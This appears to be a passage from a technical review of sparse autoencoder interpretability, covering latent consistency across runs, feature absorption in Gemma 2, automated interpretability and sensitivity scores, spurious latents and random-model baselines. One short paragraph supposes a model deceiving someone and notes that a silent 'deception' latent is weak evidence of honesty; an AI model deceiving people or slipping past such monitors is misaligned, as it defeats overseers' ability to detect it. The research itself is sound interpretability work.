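The latents that fire on a word can also vary with its context within a single trained SAE. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents that fire on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" with those that fire on it in "This is a yellow shovel". On artificial data, wide enough SAEs kept the original latents active and added new ones for the added property. But in 200 series of real prompts with up to five adjectives, adding adjectives switched off more of the noun's latents than one would expect from how little the concept had changed for a human reader.

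This result is harder to attribute to the SAE than a difference between seeds is, because the adjective also changes the model's activation on the noun. The model itself might represent a yellow shovel differently. The SAE might also have a composed latent that replaces the one for "shovel". And in a TopK SAE, as Bolik and colleagues point out, a new latent can fire only if an old one stops.

### Same direction, same firing, same effect

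Most of these comparisons rely on cosine similarities between weights. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three ways in which two latents can be similar. Decoder similarity is the cosine similarity of their decoder columns. Activation similarity measures how far they fire on the same inputs in the same proportions. If h₁ and h₂ are the two latents' activations and E is the average over inputs, it equals

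E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] E[h₂²])

This is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. Causal similarity compares how ablating each latent changes the model's output.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even when reconstruction is perfect. For example, suppose the only inputs are (1, 0) and (3, 0), and they are equally common. SAE A has one latent, with decoder column (1, 0) and activations of 1 and 3 on these inputs. SAE B has two latents with that same decoder column. One has encoder row (−1, 0) and bias 2, and the other has encoder row (1.5, 0) and bias −1.5.

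| Input | A's latent | B's "weak" latent | B's "strong" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Both SAEs reconstruct both inputs exactly. All three latents have a decoder similarity of 1 with one another, but B's two latents never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0. A's latent has an activation similarity of 0.32 with B's latent for weak signals and 0.95 with B's latent for strong ones. Comparing directions alone would suggest that B has two copies of A's latent, but the firing patterns show that B has split it by signal strength.

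Suppose the inputs are (1, 1) and (3, 3), and two latents have the decoder columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each latent's activation is 1 on the first input and 3 on the second. Together they reconstruct both inputs exactly. Their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder similarity is 0.

Neither measure determines what a latent does in the model. The columns (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which would pass any of the thresholds above. But if later layers depend only on the second coordinate, ablating one latent pushes the output in the opposite direction from ablating the other. If later layers depend only on the sum of the coordinates, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect despite being perpendicular. When the rest of the model is linear, causal similarity equals activation similarity multiplied by the cosine similarity of the two directions after the later layers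 have transformed them. Two latents that rarely fire together then can't have a high causal similarity, however similar their directions are.

Comparing decoder columns therefore tests only half of what a match requires. Paulo and Belrose's use of encoder rows helps, but whether a latent fires also depends on its bias and, in a TopK SAE, on the other latents.

Matching latents one to one also causes errors, because one latent may correspond to parts of several. Suvorikova and colleagues instead give each latent a weight, its average squared activation. They then move all the weight of one SAE onto the latents of another, keeping the average distance moved as small as possible. Latents with similar firing patterns count as close. In the absorption example with "short", 80% of the weight of the faithful "starts with S" latent would go to the absorbing SAE's latent for S, and the remaining 20%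 to its latent for "short".

Two SAEs trained on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, each have a latent that fires mainly on "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly 99% of the first latent's weight goes to the second, but this makes up only 55% of the second's weight. So the second latent contains almost all of the first and a good deal more. Agreement between SAEs also depends on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues trained 20 SAEs on this model, and all 190 pairs agreed less on stories about families than on stories about animals.

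### Is there one correct decomposition?

Models may have a true set of features even though SAEs disagree about them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from a true set of directions, and most SAE designs still missed nearly all of them. A realist can therefore say that the model has one correct decomposition and that current SAEs fail to find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss, which has many local minima where training can end up. They conclude, more cautiously, that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a universal list of the features a model uses.

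Others think that different SAEs can be made to learn the same latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency across runs and design SAEs to achieve it. If latents change with the seed, nobody can replicate a finding about a particular latent, and researchers have to relabel the latents after every run. Researchers who use latents to steer a model or remove knowledge from it also assume that those latents are well defined. When a company shares its latents but not its private training data, outsiders can trust a latent more if it appeared in several runs.

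Song and colleagues measure consistency by pairing the latents of two SAEs one to one and averaging the absolute cosine similarities of their decoder columns. TopK SAEs on language-model activations reached 0.80. This average isn't directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of latents that match under a 0.7 threshold. The average could be 0.80 even if 40% of pairs fell below that threshold, for example if those pairs had a similarity of 0.55 and the rest had 0.97.

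They also give a theoretical reason to hope that different SAEs learn the same latents. Suppose that two SAEs reconstruct their data perfectly with at most k latents active, and that no two different combinations of k latents within either SAE can give the same vector. With enough suitable data, the two SAEs must have the same decoder columns, apart from their order and scale. The condition on combinations can fail, as it did for the three columns that could make (1.6, 0.8) from two different pairs.

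The theorem also assumes a large amount of data. It uses k × C(n, k)² suitable vectors, where n is the number of latents and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For Song and colleagues' artificial test, with 16 directions of which three were active at a time, this is about 941,000. They used only 50,000, and TopK SAEs still recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for standard SAEs. So an SAE can succeed with far less data than the theorem assumes. But for SAEs like Gerasimov and colleagues', with 16,384 latents and k = 64, the number is above 10³⁶⁰, and real SAEs never reconstruct perfectly. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict whether SAEs on language models should agree.

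The experiments also conflict on which design is more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones on artificial data, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between standard SAEs than between TopK SAEs on GPT-2. In Song and colleagues' test, as in Korznikov and colleagues', every SAE had the right number of latents and the TopK SAEs had the right k.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a more direct way to get consistent latents. They pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized new SAEs with the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones, so consistency need not make reconstruction much less accurate. However, the further training made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

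Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is one correct decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. A neuron's firing is a simple event at one level and involves many ion channels at another. On this view, splitting is a problem only if one expects a single right answer. A single latent for base64 may be best for predicting when a model will write code-like text, while three latents may be best for explaining which character comes next. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several sizes of SAE and choose the one that suits the task.

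This argument works better for size than for seeds. Someone who wants finer distinctions has a reason to choose a larger SAE, but nobody has a reason to prefer seed 1 to seed 2, so differences in purpose can't explain why two runs of the same size give different latents. A pluralist could reply that the two sets of latents are equally good descriptions of one region, like the two sets of three directions in the plane. This is plausible where the latents span the same subspace. But the pluralist then has to give up the claim that each latent stands for something in particular, since the two descriptions share only the subspace.

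Pluralism still rules out some decompositions. Williams and colleagues say a good one must support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If a latent labelled "starts with S" doesn't activate on "short", its label leads to wrong predictions whatever the researcher's purpose.

### Whether a shared latent must match a feature

An unshared latent can match a feature, because a match depends on the latent, the text and the model, not on what other SAEs learn. The latent for countries in Supreme Court citations may well be an example, although its explanation score is based only on when it fires. Rare features are especially likely to be matched by unshared latents, because an SAE that leaves them out raises its loss only slightly. Suvorikova and colleagues found that, for SAEs on three larger models, the least active latents together had about 10% of the total weight but accounted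 for 28–40% of the disagreement between SAEs.

Conversely, a latent that several autoencoders learn need not match a feature of the data. Runs with different seeds start from different points, but they have the same loss and usually the same text. If a wrong latent lowers that loss, every run may learn it. In the hedging example, every run that reaches the lowest error learns the same mixture of parent and child, so the latent would be reproducible but wrong. Absorption can also recur across seeds, because it lowers the loss in every run.

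Recurrence across seeds is good evidence that a latent is not an accident of the autoencoder's starting weights. It can't rule out an error that the training objective or the data produces every time. Researchers have to compare the latent with the feature itself to detect such an error.

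## When a latent matches an interpretable feature

Researchers can't check directly whether a latent carries a real model's representation of a feature, but they can collect evidence that it does. Seven criteria address both this question and whether the latent fires on the right inputs. A latent can meet several of these criteria and fail the others.

### Seven criteria

The feature needs a definition that lets people label new inputs without looking at the latent. "Starts with S" works well because anyone can check the spelling. For a less clear feature, two people can label the same texts separately and see how often they agree. A definition fails if people change it to fit the latent's activations. One of Templeton and colleagues' latents fires on trains, ferries and tunnels, and they describe it as responding to transit infrastructure. It also fires on wormholes and, weakly, on mechanical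 instructions about which through-holes to use. Counting wormholes as transit infrastructure only because the latent fires on them would raise its measured precision without showing that it tracks the feature any better.

The labels used to test a latent can also be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B that seems to fire on ungrammatical sentences. On a standard grammar dataset, some of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labels as grammatical, such as "He will can go". When three language models voted on a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels.

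Precision should be high for weak activations as well as strong ones. To test this, researchers can sort the latent's activations by strength and label a sample from each range. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent has high precision for strong activations but not for the weakest.

Recall should be high too. To measure it, researchers have to find inputs with the feature by a method that doesn't use the latent, and then count how many of them make the latent fire. A latent for "starts with S" has lower recall if it doesn't fire on "short".

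The latent's decoder column should point in a similar direction to a probe trained on labelled activations without using the SAE. The latent in the hedging example would do worse on this test, despite its perfect precision and recall. A latent can still match a feature when its cosine similarity with the probe is below 1, because the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. A more informative check is whether one latent is far more similar to the probe than all the others.

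Ablating the latent should change behaviour that depends on the feature, and should affect unrelated behaviour much less. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show why the second condition is necessary. They looked for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the main components of a language model's layers, on six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing the task's circuit hurt accuracy more than removing a random set of components of the same size. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage, with a difference of only 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another. An SAE latent is much smaller than these circuits, but the same controls apply. Ablating a latent for "starts with S" should harm the spelling of S words more than it harms arithmetic, and more than ablating an equally active but unrelated latent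 harms the spelling of S words.

If a latent matches a feature, no other latent should represent that feature. Researchers can check this by finding inputs where the feature is present but the latent is inactive, and ablating the latents that are active there. They can also train a probe on the best latent alone and then on the best two. If adding the second latent improves the probe a lot, the feature is probably split between the two.

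The result should also hold on data other than the texts where researchers found the latent. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a latent for "living room" by its AUC, the probability that a random example with the feature gets a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The latent reached 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. It may still match a narrower feature, such as containing the English phrase "living room". Templeton and colleagues, however, report that many of their latents respond to the same concept in several languages, and in images, although they trained their SAEs only on text.

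A latent's precision can change from one dataset to another even if the latent behaves the same way on both. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of inputs with a feature and on 1% of inputs without it. If half the inputs have the feature, the latent's precision is 99%. If only one input in 1,000 has it, the precision falls to 8%, because most of the inputs the latent fires on don't have the feature.

### What the top examples leave out

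Suppose that 10,000 tokens in a sample of 1,000,000 have a certain feature. A latent fires on 9,000 tokens, of which 8,100 have the feature. Its precision is 90%, its recall is 81% and its F1 is about 0.85. The firings might divide up like this:

| Activation strength | Firings | With the feature | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Middle | 6,000 | 5,900 | 98% |
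| Weakest | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| All | 9,000 | 8,100 | 90% |

A researcher who reads the 20 strongest examples, or even the strongest 1,000, will find no errors. Twenty firings chosen at random would include two errors on average.

To find the 1,900 tokens that have the feature but don't make the latent fire, the researcher needs to start from tokens that have the feature. The latent doesn't fire on 19 in every 100 of these. Reading more firings would never reveal the misses, and a random sample of silent tokens would contain few of them, since only about one silent token in 520 has the feature.

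Ignoring the weakest 2,000 activations raises precision to 99% but lowers recall to 69% and F1 to 0.81. That trade-off suits a researcher collecting clear examples, but not someone using the latent to find every instance of a dangerous request.

### First letters in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues applied many of these tests to first letters in Gemma 2 2B. Their prompts gave the first letters of a few words and then asked for the first letter of another word, such as "dog". They recorded the activations at the final word and trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the data, keeping the rest for testing. For each letter, they then chose the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. Choosing the latent that best classified the words on its own gave nearly identical results. The SAEs came from *Gemma Scope* and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

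The latents did worse than the probes in every SAE, which is unsurprising because only the probes were trained on labels. When a latent misses a word that the probe gets right, the probe's success shows that the model's activations contained the information and the latent did not capture it.

Latent 6510, in a layer-3 SAE with an L0 of 59, has an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S", so its precision and recall are both at least 0.68. If its precision were perfect, it would miss almost a third of the tokens that start with S.

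Latent 6510 doesn't fire on the token "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and Gemma can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead. Its decoder column has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it adds about as much of the probe's direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 normally does.

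To find out whether Gemma uses this, Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents one at a time and measured the change in the logit of the right letter minus the average logit of the 25 wrong ones. Logits are the scores a model gives possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE did not itself alter the output. On "short", ablating latent 1085 changed the difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. Logits are logarithmic, so a drop of 6 in the logit for S alone would divide its odds against any other letter by about 400.

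The effect could have come from something else in latent 1085's column, such as the meaning of "short". Chanin and colleagues therefore removed the probe's direction from the column before ablating the latent again. If d is the decoder column and p the probe's direction, both of length 1, what remains is

d′ = d − (d · p)p

Since d · p = 0.12, the remainder has a length of √(1 − 0.12²), or about 0.993. The second ablation therefore removed almost everything latent 1085 contributes except its small component along the probe, and removing this had no significant effect. Gemma must therefore be using the component along the probe to represent that "short" starts with S, which is also evidence that Gemma uses the probe's direction.

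Chanin and colleagues also tested the chosen latents more broadly, by setting the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and giving the latent for a randomly chosen letter its usual strength. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often made Gemma name the new letter. The main latents therefore carry much of the information about first letters. But the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others, a difference the averages don't show. Absorption would produce such failures, because setting a latent to zero does nothing if it was already inactive.

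Precision and recall varied greatly with L0. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, so no single L0 was best for every letter.

The letter L had a different problem, because its feature was split by case. In one layer-0 SAE, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on those that start with a capital "L". Adding a second latent to a one-latent probe for L raised its F1 by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, a second latent made almost no difference. Neither L latent matches "starts with L", but each may match a narrower feature that is easy to state and check. Chanin and colleagues consider such splits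 fairly harmless. Latent 6510 doesn't match a narrower feature of this kind, because nobody could apply the definition "starts with S, except for the words on which the latent doesn't fire" to a new word.

To measure how common absorption is, they took words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter activated. A word counted as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest ablation effect was at least slightly aligned with the probe and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words with the letter that the probe classified correctly.

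They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from *Gemma Scope* and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with the number of latents and fell with L0, and it varied widely between letters. These rates are probably underestimates, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, and ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

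First letters are unusually easy to label, and they may be atypical in other ways. Every word has a fixed first letter, so a latent for a single word can always absorb the first-letter feature. A feature such as "expresses doubt" has no fixed list of words, and we can't tell from the study whether absorption is as common for features like that.

### How automated interpretability scores work

Once a language model has written an explanation of a latent, researchers can test the explanation with a second model. This model receives the explanation and some new texts, and predicts where the latent will fire. The automated interpretability score measures how well these predictions agree with the latent's real activations. Bills and colleagues proposed the method for neurons in 2023. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) reports that it has become standard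 for SAEs.

A score of this kind mainly measures precision. Take the latent with 90% precision and 81% recall, and suppose the judge sees ten tokens in context on which the latent fires and ten random ones on which it is silent. If the explanation names the right feature and the judge applies it perfectly, the judge will predict firing for nine of the ten firing tokens on average. It will predict silence for nearly all of the silent ones, because only 0.2% of silent tokens have the feature. The expected accuracy is 94.9%.

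Now suppose the latent's recall is only 40%, with the same precision. The share of silent tokens that have the feature rises to 0.6%, and the expected accuracy falls to 94.7%. Halving the recall lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points. To detect the difference, the test would need many silent texts that have the feature, and someone would have to find them without using the latent.

Other designs also leave recall mostly untested. In one step of *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a language model reads an explanation and a set of passages with the most active words marked, and decides for each passage whether the explanation covers the marked words. The latent fires in every passage, so this step can't reveal misses. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses no explanation. A judge sees four texts on which the latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and has to pick the odd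 one out, which guessing would achieve 20% of the time. This tests whether the latent's firings have something recognisable in common, and the final score averages over strong and weak activations. But a latent that fires on only a tenth of recipes could get a perfect score, as long as it fires only on recipes.

None of these scores measures the decoder column's direction or the effect of ablation. They also depend on the judge and on the explanation, if there is one, so a low score can have several causes. When Tian and colleagues looked at latents with low automated scores that fired reliably on similar texts, most seemed interpretable. High scores also need a baseline, such as the scores of latents from a model with random weights.

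### Specificity and sensitivity

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues made an early large-scale attempt to measure precision for abstract features. Bricken and colleagues had been able to count Arabic characters, but "brain sciences" can't be counted that way. Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate how well the text matched the proposed interpretation on about 1,000 activations per latent. They called this property specificity. They reported ratings for four latents, including the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and had chosen all four because their interpretations were straightforward.

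The strongest activations all matched the interpretations well, but weaker activations matched them less well. Templeton and colleagues suggested several reasons. Weak activations might represent the model's low confidence or a weak response to related ideas. The SAE might separate features imperfectly, other features might interfere, or the interpretation might be slightly wrong. If a weak activation represents low confidence, some false alarms are the model's own mistakes, but if the SAE separates features imperfectly, the latent does not fully match the feature.

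Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about weak activations, because the strongest ones affect the model most. This is a reasonable argument about influence on behaviour, but it doesn't help anyone who treats every activation as a sign that the feature is present. They also found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires on text that fits its interpretation.

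Tian and colleagues measured something close to this. They collected 15 passages on which a latent fires and had a language model write ten new passages like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. The language model isn't given an explanation of the latent, so a bad explanation can't make a good latent look unreliable.

They tested an SAE with about a million latents from *Gemma Scope*. Of 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. With only ten passages per latent, chance may explain some of the 82. If the passages were independent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23.

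Human annotators confirmed that the generated passages were suitable. They judged 62 passages on which a latent had failed to fire, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of these "indistinguishable" from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of generated passages on which it had fired.

Tian and colleagues conclude that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity", but the 82 are only 6% of the high-scoring latents. However, the test excluded latents that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and those that often needed more context than a short passage provides. These exclusions removed 79% of latents at the largest size, and the excluded latents may be less reliable.

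Sensitivity measures recall on texts like the latent's own examples, which may cover only a small part of the feature its label describes, so a latent can have high sensitivity but low recall for that feature. If all 15 passages contain the English phrase "living room", the new passages probably will too, and a latent that ignores French will still get a high score.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents keep firing when a text is paraphrased. In TopK SAEs on GPT-2, latents that fired on at least half of all activations almost always kept firing. Latents that fired on 0.5% to 5% of activations kept firing only 65% of the time in an SAE with 3,072 latents, and 58.5% of the time in one with 12,288 latents and a higher K.

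When width and K were varied separately, K accounted for most of the difference in sensitivity. Raising K from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the average sensitivity of the rarer latents from 0.645 to 0.497. Sensitivity probably fell because many of the rarer latents are close to the TopK cutoff, so a paraphrase that changes the scores slightly can push them below it. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% stopped firing after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

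These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity rises with L0 and falls with width, from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with about a million. The two studies tested latents that fire at very different rates. An average latent in the million-latent SAE fires on about 0.01% of tokens, and even the "rare" latents in Huang and colleagues' study fire at least 50 times as often. Huang and colleagues also used a different test, based on paraphrases, which can remove the feature itself. For example, a latent for "starts with S" should stop firing if "small" becomes "little". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some latents may track wording that a paraphrase changes, so low sensitivity to meaning is not always a fault.

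### Wrong labels and spurious latents

A latent can also be a good detector of something other than what its label describes. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no datasets to look for such cases. For each dataset, they found the best single latent in an SAE with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and had GPT-4o explain it from its activations.

Latent 50817 was the best latent for telling whether a place is in Italy, with an AUC of 0.989, but its explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the latent fires on Italian concepts and that the explanation is wrong. The latent might also respond to Italian-sounding names, including those of many researchers. A dataset of place names can't distinguish these possibilities. Either way, someone searching the explanations for "Italy" would not have found this latent.

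Other latents did well for reasons unrelated to the intended feature:

| Latent | Dataset | AUC | What the latent seems to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10555 | headlines from the Obama administration | 0.782 | strings of numbers |
| 105150 | AI-written or human-written text | 0.816 | full stops and other punctuation |
| 106376 | three datasets on news topics | 0.988–0.991 | length of the text |

Latent 105150 succeeded because the AI-written texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop and the human-written ones with a space. Its explanation, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", was also wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues might have called it an "AI-written text" latent if they had relied on the dataset's name, or a latent for statistics if they had relied on the explanation.

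Latent 106376 had an AUC above 0.98 on each of three news topics, which would be unlikely for a latent for a single topic. Its explanation mentions mathematical and programming notation, which does not suggest text length either. As with sentiment and topic, distinguishing the feature from such a shortcut requires other data, such as texts that all have the same length or final character.

A latent may help detect a feature by being inactive when the feature is present. The best latent for telling whether a historical figure was male, latent 81210, had an AUC of 0.892 and the explanation "references to female individuals". This explanation fits the task because the one-latent probe could identify men by the latent's inactivity. Calling it a "male" latent would wrongly suggest that it fires on references to men.

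### From evidence to wording

The evidence for a latent determines how much researchers can claim about it. In this table, each row assumes the evidence in the rows above it:

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The strongest activations are on S words | "Latent 6510 fires most strongly on tokens starting with S" |
| Precision is high at every strength | "Latent 6510 fires mostly on tokens starting with S" |
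| Recall is high on independently labelled tokens | "Latent 6510 detects tokens starting with S" |
| The decoder column is close to the probe's direction | "Latent 6510 adds a direction from which a probe can read the letter" |
| Ablation impairs spelling more than controls do | "The model uses what latent 6510 adds when it spells S words" |
| No other latent carries the feature, and the result holds on other data | "The model represents this feature, and this latent captures it" |

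The last wording makes two claims, and for "starts with S" only the first is well supported. The evidence that Gemma represents the letter comes from the probe and from the projection experiment on "short", where latent 6510 was inactive. It is accurate to say that Gemma represents whether a token starts with S, and that latent 6510 detects most such tokens but misses "short", where latent 1085 encodes the letter. "The S latent" is convenient shorthand for latent 6510, as long as readers don't assume that a word starts with another letter whenever the latent is inactive.

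The same applies when a latent labelled "deception" does not activate. A developer would need to know the latent's recall on cases where the model itself deceives someone before treating this as evidence of honesty, and such cases are much harder to label than the first letters of words.

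## Whether standard scores can certify a match

Researchers have examined few latents as closely as latent 6510. For most latents they have only standard scores, usually averaged over a whole SAE. The most common are the automated interpretability score, the accuracy of probes that use one or a few latents (sparse probing), and the success of attempts to change a model's answers by editing its latents (causal editing).

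Researchers can test whether a high score is evidence of a match by computing the same score in a null case, where they know that what they are looking for is missing. Suppose 80% of an SAE's latents score above 0.8. If only 8% do in the null case, a score above 0.8 favours the real case by ten to one. If 78% do, it favours the real case by only 1.03 to one, which is almost no evidence.

A null test can only show that a score fails to detect whatever the null case lacks. One null case is an SAE trained on a language model with random weights. The model has learned nothing from text, but the SAE can still learn from the model's activations. Another is an SAE with random decoder columns, which has no learned directions, although its encoder may still have learned when each latent should fire.

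### Autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before its first training step. For the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors the model starts with for each token.

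They also needed a control in which the score ought to fail. They used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the vectors for two occurrences of "cat" had nothing in common.

A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents per SAE, then used them to judge whether the right words were marked in a passage. On Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed close to 0.5, the score for guessing. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

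The result held when Heap and colleagues used ten times as much training data, and for SAEs of several sizes. On Pythia 1B, they tried SAEs with only twice as many latents as the model has dimensions and only four active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse but had similar interpretability scores. So the score depended little on either the quality of the SAE or the model's training.

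The latents suggest why. In a version of Pythia 6.9B with random weights and embeddings, latent 6069 at layer 4 fires on "Christian" both in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in "Christian leaders". At layer 12 of the model before training, another latent fires on "trainers", whether the word means coaches, shoes or simulators for practising a task. Such latents can arise without the network having learned what the words mean, because every occurrence of a token starts from the same vector and the random layers leave enough of it intact for an SAE to detect.

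A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the activation vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and z lists how strongly each feature is present. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The list z has not changed, so the output is still a sparse sum of the same features, but their directions are now the columns of WD. An SAE trained on the output could therefore learn latents with the same firing patterns as before.

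Real layers do more than multiply matrices, and Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks create sparse structure of their own. In a toy experiment, they passed data through a small random network and trained SAEs on the outputs. The outputs were almost as easy to reconstruct sparsely when the inputs were Gaussian noise as when the inputs were built from sparse features. They leave open how much each explanation contributes in transformers.

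Latent 6069 may well match the data feature "this token is 'Christian'", because the random network encodes which token it has received and the latent could carry that encoding. But the match would not be evidence of what a model learns from text. A latent in a trained model could also track only the token, even if its label is "Christianity". Researchers could check this by testing the latent on the name of Hans Christian Andersen and on passages about churches that never use the word "Christian".

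To look for latents that respond to more than one token, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top passages, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token and 2 for one that fires equally on four. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, while in random models it was generally lower and did not rise this way. High entropy alone does not indicate an abstract feature, because the control's latents had high entropy but their explanations failed. Some latents in the trained Pythia 6.9B, however, had high entropy and high interpretability scores. In the random versions, latents that fired on more tokens tended to have worse explanations.

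The average score does not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score does not show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, which leaves open the possibility that they do.

Testing for some features, such as "starts with S", would show directly that a model is untrained. With random embeddings, the vectors for "sun" and "short" are no more similar than those for "sun" and "dog", so a probe for this feature could memorise the words in its training set but would do no better than chance on other words.

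### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and made part of the SAE random instead. They used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with 73,728 latents per SAE for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder columns keep their random starting directions, while the encoder learns.
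- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder rows keep their random starting values, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder columns can turn during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The main comparison is often given as three pairs of scores, but these draw on two different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.90 and 0.72 for the fully trained SAE. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for the fully trained SAE.

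The next table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. It also includes versions of the soft-frozen decoder with stricter limits. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of the single best latent.

| SAE | How far decoder columns can turn | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | no limit | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
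| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0° | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, random but shaped like the activations | 0° | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | no limit | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline did as well as the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder did worse at probing, and the frozen decoder did much worse at editing. Korznikov and colleagues drew the columns of the frozen decoder with the best probing score from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so that decoder was not purely random.

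They trained three SAEs of each kind. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons across both models and all baselines, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three runs of each kind, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two kinds of SAE perform equally well.

Even so, the baselines did surprisingly well. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.50, so the best frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents. The test picks the best latent for each concept, and among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with it by chance.

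The editing results are less informative at the other two layers. To change where the model places Paris, for example, the test trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from another city, such as Tokyo. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, since it would get 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second.

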